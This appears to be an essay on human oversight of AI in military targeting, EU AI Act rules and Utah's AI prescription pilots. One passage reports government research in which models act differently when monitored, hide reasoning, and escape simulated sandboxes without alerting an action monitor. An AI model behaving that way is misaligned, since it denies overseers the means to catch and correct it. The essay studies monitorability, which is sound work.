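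In remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a speaker says that a human in the loop may provide accountability "in the thin sense", because everyone knows whom to blame. The speaker argues that this is not enough unless that person has been prepared through training, certification, regular exercises and engineers working alongside military units. Without that preparation, the operator is a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

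Lawmakers had been trying to write better rules since the spring. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that most rely on human judgement as the main safeguard, but none fully defines meaningful human control. The bills do not settle how much time or information an operator needs, or whether someone can judge hundreds of recommendations independently in a hurry.

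Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained people. Maven would have failed such a test early on, when it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require testing with a realistic number of civilians present. Both requirements address a system's pattern of failures, which a lone operator cannot discover.

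A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This comes closest to requiring the separate evidence that reviewers lacked at Minab. But people wrote the outdated database entry on the school, so it could have counted as a non-AI source. The rule would protect civilians much better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the first.

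On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require keeping records of how a system selected targets and collecting reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use those records to see how long officers spent on each target, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over Lavender. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom to decide the details. Liang notes that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the systems, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

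### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits on how their models are used, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

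The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could switch off a model that a unit depends on in combat, and in a democracy elected officials and courts should decide what an army may do. Trump's memorandum made this concern policy by requiring that no company be able to block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, and exceptions can last no more than a year.

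But "any lawful use" is a loose limit when the law requires "feasible" precautions and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The developer may also know more than any commander about where a model fails. If the government overrides a supplier's warning that a model is unfit for some task, it takes on more of the responsibility for what follows, because it can no longer say it did not know.

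Anthropic's limit on weapons would have done little to protect the people in Minab even if the Pentagon had accepted it, because it applied to fully autonomous weapons and Maven leaves the formal decision to a person. Directive 3000.09 draws much the same boundary. The Pentagon also did not depend on Anthropic alone. In a sworn statement in June, its chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work in Iran. That work helped the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

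### The UN talks

Governments are negotiating over autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group met again at the start of September 2026 to discuss a draft of a new agreement. Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force in its 1 September statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that most others support.

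A binding treaty would be harder to rewrite than a Pentagon directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the two congressional committees that draft the defence bill, complains that US law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from choosing and killing a person without real human control. But the experts are discussing weapons that act without a person's approval, and a treaty limited to those weapons would not cover Maven or Lavender as their users describe them.

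Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch asked states to use them to clarify how existing law applies and where new law is needed. For decision support, states could usefully clarify whether a commander who could have slowed down may still claim that checking the target was not feasible.

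## The European Union's rule that people must oversee high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, though it does not apply to military uses. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets welfare benefits and identifying faces in a crowd. Annex I also covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

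A caseworker at a benefits office is in much the same position as the duty officer. Software recommends stopping some families' payments, and the caseworker must accept or reject each recommendation. A mistake could leave a family without an income.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the oversight rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include accuracy and data quality, so the Act treats the overseer as an extra safeguard, not as a substitute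 for a working system.

Under the third paragraph, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. For the benefits software, the provider might build in a screen showing the records behind each recommendation. It might also specify that a caseworker at the office must phone the family before stopping a payment.

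The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies each item to the benefits office.

| The overseer must be able to | What the caseworker might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Test results for families like those in this district |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on how people come to rely too much on such software |
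| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 90 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to keep paying a family that the software has flagged |
| Stop the system safely | A way to halt the recommendations without halting the payments |

The first ability is close to knowing the system's failure pattern, and the third may involve knowing the grounds for a particular output. Nothing on the list requires the overseer to know how the system works inside. That is sensible, but the list leaves out time and separate evidence, which reviewers lacked in Gaza and at Minab. A caseworker with 20 seconds for each family could nominally have all five abilities but too little time to use them.

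### From "fully" to "properly"

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 would have required measures that let overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final law changed this to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

The draft required overseers to fully understand a system's limitations, though not its mechanism. Nobody can know all the limitations of a trained model, because some appear only when conditions change. Taken literally, the draft would have outlawed most of the systems it was supposed to regulate. The new wording allows for the fact that overseers will know only some of a system's faults.

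The clause also leaves open which limitations are relevant. The provider decides first, because it writes the instructions for use, and it has a commercial reason to keep the list of faults short. Under the same clause, overseers are meant to detect "unexpected performance", which no list of known faults can describe.

### What the organisation must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2021 draft had no such requirement in its article on users' duties. Authority matters because an override button is of little use to a caseworker whose manager treats every override as a mistake.

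Article 26 also gives the organisation tasks that a lone overseer could not do. The organisation must monitor how the system performs and keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. The benefits office, for example, could compare the logs with the results of appeals and discover that a third of the software's recommendations in one district were wrong.

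Neither article limits the number of cases that one person may handle. "Necessary support" could include enough time, and it would be hard to call a 20-second check of a family's finances effective. But Article 26 leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff and resources. Regulators and courts will have to decide how far that freedom goes.

### A delayed start and a military exemption

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that followed in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards companies would use to show compliance and the national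 authorities that would supervise them. The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The rules will not apply to systems already on the European market when they take effect, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Providers may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office installs its software in 2027 and the design stays the same, the software could run until that date without meeting Article 14.

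The amending law also weakened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now take measures to "support" their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training.

Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. A European army could therefore use a system like Maven or Lavender without complying with Article 14, and its commanders would be bound by the laws of war instead. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply to a police force that adopted an army's face-recognition software.

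### Two people for each face match

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 specifies a number of overseers. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a list of wanted people. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The 2021 draft also required two people to check a match, but did not say that they had to check separately or have any particular competence. The final text added both requirements, but also an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A border officer with a long queue has a practical reason to want a quicker check, but a wrong match at a border or a police station can lead to detention.

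How much a second person helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses a share *m* of wrong matches. If their misses are independent, both miss *m*². Now let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both always miss the same errors. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability *m*, the definition of correlation is

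*r* = (share both miss − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Rearranging gives

share both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.3, one reviewer misses 300 of every 1,000 wrong matches. Two reviewers miss fewer, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the correlation between their misses rises.

| Correlation *r* | Wrong matches both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 195 |
| 0.8 | 258 |
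| 1 | 300 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second reviewer catches only 42, or 14 percent, of the 300 errors the first one missed. The same reviewer working alone would catch 70 percent of all errors.

Two reviewers' errors on face matches could easily be highly correlated. The software searches a large list for the most similar face, so many of its mistakes will be people who look alike, and a match that fools one reviewer will often fool another. Separate checks prevent the first reviewer's answer from influencing the second, but both may still be looking at the same blurred photograph.

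Two reviewers also discard more correct matches, because either can block one. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches and their errors are independent, the pair will reject nearly 10 percent.

As at Minab, separate evidence, such as travel records, would usually help more than a second look at the same material. Article 26 comes closer to requiring such evidence when police use face recognition on recorded footage, because it bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. It does not specify what other evidence is enough, so a police force might argue that one officer's agreement with the match is sufficient.

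### A second person in the cockpit

Researchers in the 1990s used flight simulations to test whether a second person reduces the errors people make with automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch their position on a map and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do.

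The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better on either measure.

If the members of each pair had made errors independently, as in the top row of the table, the pairs should have followed far fewer wrong instructions. The formula predicts about 1.8 out of six for a pair of students who would each follow 3.25 alone. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference of that size, but it could easily have missed a small benefit.

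This experiment did not quite test the European rule. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the crew could act without two separate verdicts. A companion experiment at NASA found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone, so it could not measure what the second pilot added.

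A second reviewer could make things worse, because people often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A careful reviewer working alone might miss 30 percent of wrong matches, while two who share the work might each miss 40 percent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.8, about 35 percent of wrong matches would get past both of them, which is more than the single reviewer would miss.

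The student experiment is also relevant to the duty to remain aware of automation bias. Some students learned about the bias and the errors it causes, and were told to verify every instruction. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students only that they must verify the instructions did not significantly help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one.

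Awareness therefore seems useful, but the students who had it still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. They also did no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. A caseworker with similar training might question more of the software's recommendations but still overlook a family the software failed to flag.

### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who now teaches at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial software without fixing it.

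Suppose a benefits agency will accept 5 wrong decisions in every 100, and the software it wants to buy makes 20. Officials assume that caseworkers will catch 80 percent of the errors, leaving 4, so they buy it. If the caseworkers catch only 30 percent, 14 remain. The agency is then using software it would have rejected without human review, because officials overestimated how many errors caseworkers would catch.

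Green also argues that such policies let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. When a family wrongly loses its payments, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, which would make the caseworker a moral crumple zone. The caseworker may have had little chance to do better. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

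Experiments on people reviewing AI advice support much of the first claim, although very experienced reviewers sometimes did well. The second claim depends on how officials behave, and laboratory tests of reviewers provide little evidence about that. Some agencies might buy the same software with or without an oversight rule, in which case even a weak reviewer would prevent some harm.

### Whether the duty can improve design

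Supporters of Article 14 can reply that it does more than put a person at the end of the process, because it requires providers to make a system possible to oversee before they sell it. The Act also sets separate accuracy requirements, so a provider cannot lawfully rely on a caseworker to correct software that is often wrong. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

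A similar duty might have changed the Uber test car. Its engineers would have had to explain how an operator could step in effectively when the software began to hold back braking without warning. Even if a warning had not helped the operator, the company would have had to examine the lack of one before the car went on the road.

The threat of a fine works only if a regulator can tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that there are still no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. It adds that research suggests such requirements are particularly hard to test. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but the European standards that companies are waiting for were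 late enough to delay the law.

If companies do not have to test whether oversight works, they may choose measures that are easy to document. A provider could add a "Verify" label to every recommendation and cite it to an inspector as evidence that it had addressed automation bias, although the label made no difference in Skitka's experiment. It would be better to measure how trained overseers perform with planted errors, as the experiments on doctors did, but Article 14 does not expressly require this.

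### Proof before deployment

As an alternative, Green proposes moving the main check from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

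The benefits agency would have to run a trial before buying the software. If its caseworkers caught 30 percent of the errors, officials would know that 14 in every 100 decisions were likely to remain wrong after the checks, and they could reject the software or pay for longer checks. Officials would also find it harder to blame a caseworker later for missing errors that the trial had predicted caseworkers would miss.

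Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some other users to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, but it need not include evidence that they can. The organisation must report the result to a regulator but does not need the public's approval.

Green's proposal would take time and money, and an agency would have to repeat the trial after major software changes. Still, an agency that cannot afford to test its reviewers has little basis for promising that they will protect anyone. Public review would be difficult for police systems whose details must stay secret. The proposal also covers only governments, while many Annex III uses are private, such as a company ranking job applicants.

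## Utah's AI prescriptions and trust based on a tested record

Green wants governments to collect evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, while Utah is collecting evidence about the AI system itself. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-permitted pilot in which its software issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Physicians check every prescription at the start and fewer as the software builds a record. If the record is good enough, patients will get prescriptions that no physician has seen, whether or not anyone can understand how the software assesses a patient's face.

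### From every patient to a sample

An adult in Utah who wants treatment fills in a questionnaire in Nolla's app and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The software can choose only from preapproved treatments. It offers creams and other skin treatments but no pills, and it does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

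For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software passes to a doctor. ABC News reports two physicians in the first stage and a sample of a tenth of each month's prescriptions in the last, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician and a weekly sample.

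The pilot can move to its next stage only if physicians have agreed with the software at least 95 percent of the time, no patient has had a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing.

Utah has also partly settled who is responsible for a mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical harm from the software's outputs. A patient harmed in the last stage could pursue the company, which could not shift the blame to a physician because none would have signed the prescription. But the state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. It is unclear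 whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What 500 patients can reveal

Suppose a share *p* of the software's prescriptions is wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that *n* patients include at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 99 percent |
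| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |

The first 100 patients are therefore a reasonable test for common errors, but if errors are rare, such as one in 1,000 prescriptions, the physicians will probably finish the first stage without seeing one.

A clean record still sets an upper limit on the error rate. Statisticians usually set that limit at the rate that would have given a clean record only a 5 percent chance, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For 500 patients, that is 0.6 percent. The true rate could be far lower, but a much higher one would probably have produced an error among those patients.

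An error rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. That may be tolerable for acne creams, which Nolla chose to start with partly because the risks are low, but it would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error, which doctors in experiments often failed to do. If Nolla's reviewers caught half of the errors and the true error rate were 1 percent, they would have only a 39 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 patients. A clean record for 500 patients would then support an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the true error rate.

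The pilot's targets are also easier to meet than they may sound. If physicians agreed with the software only 93 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements out of the first 100. And if one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61 percent chance of no serious reactions among 500 patients.

### What agreement measures

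Utah has been running a similar pilot since January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. When the software recommended a renewal, the first physician to review the case agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other cases, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

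The same Doctronic software would fail a 95 percent target on the first count and pass it on the second. The counting method also matters for the acne pilot if two physicians review each of its first cases. Doctronic's sample was also small, and its own physicians reviewed it. The state has since started an independent review.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it limits what further agreement figures can show. If two competent doctors disagree about one case in ten, a system that matches the better doctor every time will still seem wrong fairly often. High agreement could also mean that the doctors and the software share a mistake.

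Some of Utah's other targets are much stricter. The Utah Department of Commerce, whose *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defends the Doctronic pilot, has also described a renewals pilot by a company called Legion. Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000. If the doctors reviewing Legion's cases differ as much as Doctronic's did, even an excellent system would miss those targets unless the reviewers decided doubtful cases in its favor.

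The content of the disagreements is more informative. Utah has each of Doctronic's disagreements scored for risk, and the risks were generally mild, according to the slides. For acne, the state could also measure the software against patients' reported results, as well as doctors' opinions, by asking patients some weeks later whether their skin had improved and whether the treatment had hurt them.

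In April, 11 of the 14 licensing board members asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after it was running. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was fair in April, but it does not apply to the later stages, when the software will issue renewals before anyone reviews them.

### Trust without insight

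Several philosophers think a good record can be enough to justify trust. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek discuss computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program against known answers, changing its assumptions to see whether the result holds, reviewing its past successes and failures, and using experts' knowledge of the subject.

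Alex John London makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, which was more useful to patients than a theory. Many treatments backed by convincing theories have also later failed in trials. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, doctors should care more about a system's measured accuracy than about whether its decisions can be explained.

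Patients already trust human experts on a similar basis. A dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance may not be able to explain how, but has passed exams and treated many people, and a licensing board can investigate complaints. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a similar licensing system for AI, with common standards for when a tool is ready for clinical use, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

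This is a strong argument for trusting software that does the same limited job thousands of times and whose results somebody can check. But it depends on the quality of the record, and a record from an acne clinic is much easier to trust than one from a war.

### Where a good record misleads

A tested record is weakest as evidence about rare disasters. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units mistakenly engaged about one friendly flight in 20,000. To support a claim of a lower rate, the Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the first 30 days of the war. Peacetime exercises could supply more cases, but only if they included the unusual combinations of faults that cause accidents.

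An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose 25 of Nolla's first 500 patients have a condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment, and the software gets all 25 right. So few cases can only support an upper limit of about 11 percent on the error rate for such patients. If Nolla later expands to a place where that condition is common, its excellent overall record will be weak evidence that the software works well there.

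The software may change too. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, whom TechTarget cites, warns that vendors may substantially alter an AI tool with less scrutiny once a health system has accepted it. Checking a sample of prescriptions gives some protection. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and an update made 2 percent of them wrong, a reviewer who checked 100 would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error, assuming the reviewer recognised it. But by the end of the month, about 20 patients would have received the wrong treatment.

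Past accuracy is a weaker guide for a military system than for software that prescribes acne treatment, because an enemy will try to fool the system. If fighters learn that it looks for trucks outside weapons stores, they can hide the trucks or park them outside a bakery. The system's past accuracy will then overstate how well it performs, and the longer it is in use, the more time the enemy has to learn how it works. Tests in which experts try to deceive the system are more informative than a list of past successes, though an enemy may still think of something the experts did not.

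Armies also get much less reliable feedback than doctors do. A patient with a burning face can message a physician through the app. After an air strike, the people who know that the building was a bakery may be dead, or the army may not believe them. If a system misidentifies 10 percent of its targets and the army discovers one in ten of those mistakes, the army's records will show an error rate of 1 percent. Data from more strikes would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

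### Knowing a system as a handler knows an animal

Soldiers may still learn something about an opaque system by working with it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) compares a skilled operator to an animal handler, who notices small cues about what the animal is likely to do. Over time, an operator could learn to recognise when a system is near the limit of its abilities. Wood and Rebera think this judgement cannot be reduced to rules and depends on character, including the honesty to admit one's own limits.

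They also treat a person's judgement as a resource that can run out. In their main example, a commander is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She could let an opaque system handle a narrow task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, and save her attention for harder decisions.

By default, Wood and Rebera would advise her against using the system. She should first seek help from subordinates or from software that follows fixed, known rules. If she lacks even a minimal understanding of how the opaque system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, she should not deploy it at all. If she knows only a little, she should limit where and how long it operates.

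That last condition is the most useful part of the argument, and it would rule out some current practice. The duty officer who has no test results from the new town arguably lacks this minimal understanding, however experienced or honest.

The comparison with an animal handler is less convincing for targeting software. A handler spends months with one animal and usually finds out quickly if they have misread it, while an officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn what was inside. Wood and Rebera also note that developers sometimes retrain systems within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version, so what an officer has learned about the old version may not apply to the new one.

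People also find it hard to judge their own limits when they most need to. Wood and Rebera accept that an overloaded commander may not notice small lapses at first, and they see institutional rules as a useful check on snap judgements. A simple rule, such as a maximum number of hours on shift, seems safer than relying on exhausted people to recognise their own exhaustion.

### Intentions or error rates

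By contrast, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues in the 2026 essay *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion* that a person who approves an AI system's plan needs to know what the system intends. Maoz says there is an "intention gap" between what the system computes and what the person can understand in time.

Suppose a planning system has the goal of closing an enemy supply route for as long as possible, and it recommends bombing a bridge at eight in the morning. The officer sees a military target and a high chance of success, and approves. The officer doesn't know that the system chose that time because the bridge would be full of commuters, whose wrecked cars would block the road for days.

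One reply to Maoz is that the software involved in the strike on the school in Minab was working from an old record and had no hidden aim. On this view, discussing a machine's intentions distracts from work that engineers know how to do. They can test each part of a targeting system separately, publish its error rates, and require it to outperform the people who did the work before. One part could be used solely to flag outdated records. A naval officer who launches a cruise missile needs to know how often it misses and why, but isn't expected to understand its guidance code.

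The reply is right about Minab, provided testers have correct answers to compare the system's output with. If they had scored Maven's recommendations against the official database, the school would have counted as a correctly identified military site.

Testing could also reveal the problem in the bridge example, if testers counted the civilians each plan would kill as well as the days the road stayed closed. They could compare many plans and notice that the system kept choosing rush hour, without looking inside it. But they would have to think of measuring civilian deaths, and Maoz is partly concerned about reasons that nobody has thought to look for. A system that performs well in tests but differently in use would be a more serious problem, because even a long and accurately kept record could then be misleading.

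### Reading what a model writes

There is some evidence of such differences. The British government's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Interpretability research can help specialists find some hidden behaviours of this kind before a model is deployed, but it cannot yet show that none remain.

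An easier method is to read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. Companies commonly use one AI system to read another's reasoning and actions and stop it before it does harm. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

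One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

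Watching a model's actions has become less dependable too. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of runs. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

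The institute still considers monitoring useful. Far less can go unnoticed in software that picks an acne cream from a fixed list than in an agent that works alone for hours. But an investigator who reads an agent's written reasoning after an accident can no longer assume that it includes the important steps.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people can rely on an AI system's work without knowing its record, reasoning or intentions. If the system writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, even if the proof is 17 million lines long. A person reading that proof at ten seconds a line would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

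A Lean checker accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. It would therefore reject an invalid step whether the AI system understood the argument or was trying to deceive someone.

People would still have to confirm that the final statement is the one they wanted to prove and that its definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. They would also have to trust the checking program. But this is little work compared with reading the proof, and anyone who doubts the result can run the check again.

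Targeting has no such checker, because no one can prove from axioms that a building holds weapons. The evidence comes from photographs, intercepted messages or people on the ground, and any of these can be wrong or out of date. The laws of war also require judgments that no one has turned into a formula, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Nor can an army repeat a strike to see whether the first one was a mistake.

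A computer could still check parts of the process, such as by blocking the release of a target unless the file contained a photograph from the past week and a report from a second source. That would stop some careless approvals, but the program could confirm only that the photograph was recent, and a person would still have to look at it to recognise that the building was a bakery.

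## Proposals to divide oversight and responsibility among many people

An army could divide oversight of its software among designers, testers, operators, commanders and outside reviewers, none of whom knows everything about the system and its use. For example, a duty officer with four minutes to check a building flagged by the software can look at a photograph but cannot test the software, while the engineers who tested it may know how often it is wrong but have never seen the building. Dividing the work does not make it safe, since analysts, headquarters staff and commanders all had a part in the strike on the school in Minab. It also leaves open whether at least one of these people must understand the system.

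### One person who understands the system

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that at least one person must understand an autonomous system. Campaigners and governments had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. The paper defines it by two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

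Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. In one example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies failed this condition. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapons-store detector that had actually learned to recognise parked trucks would also fail, however good its test score.

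Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

The same person has to both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap when a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The gap exists even though someone meets each requirement. The Patriot crews were in a similar position because the Army's test results never reached them.

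The account allows an army to divide nearly everything else among its members. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets it as designed for systems that many people build and run, where control exists as long as some of them meet the conditions. The duty officer could be unaware of the software's faults, provided someone else in the chain knew about them.

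The demand also covers only the system's abilities and effects, so nobody has to understand the mechanism or know about any particular target. A general who had studied the software's test results could satisfy it for a strike on a bakery the general had never heard of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm as well as settle blame, but a person who understands the system in general may have no chance to notice the bakery.

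They doubted in 2018 that commanders could meet even this standard. They cited a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Generals could not investigate most of this personally and would have to rely on what other people told them.

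### Knowing something because someone else knows it

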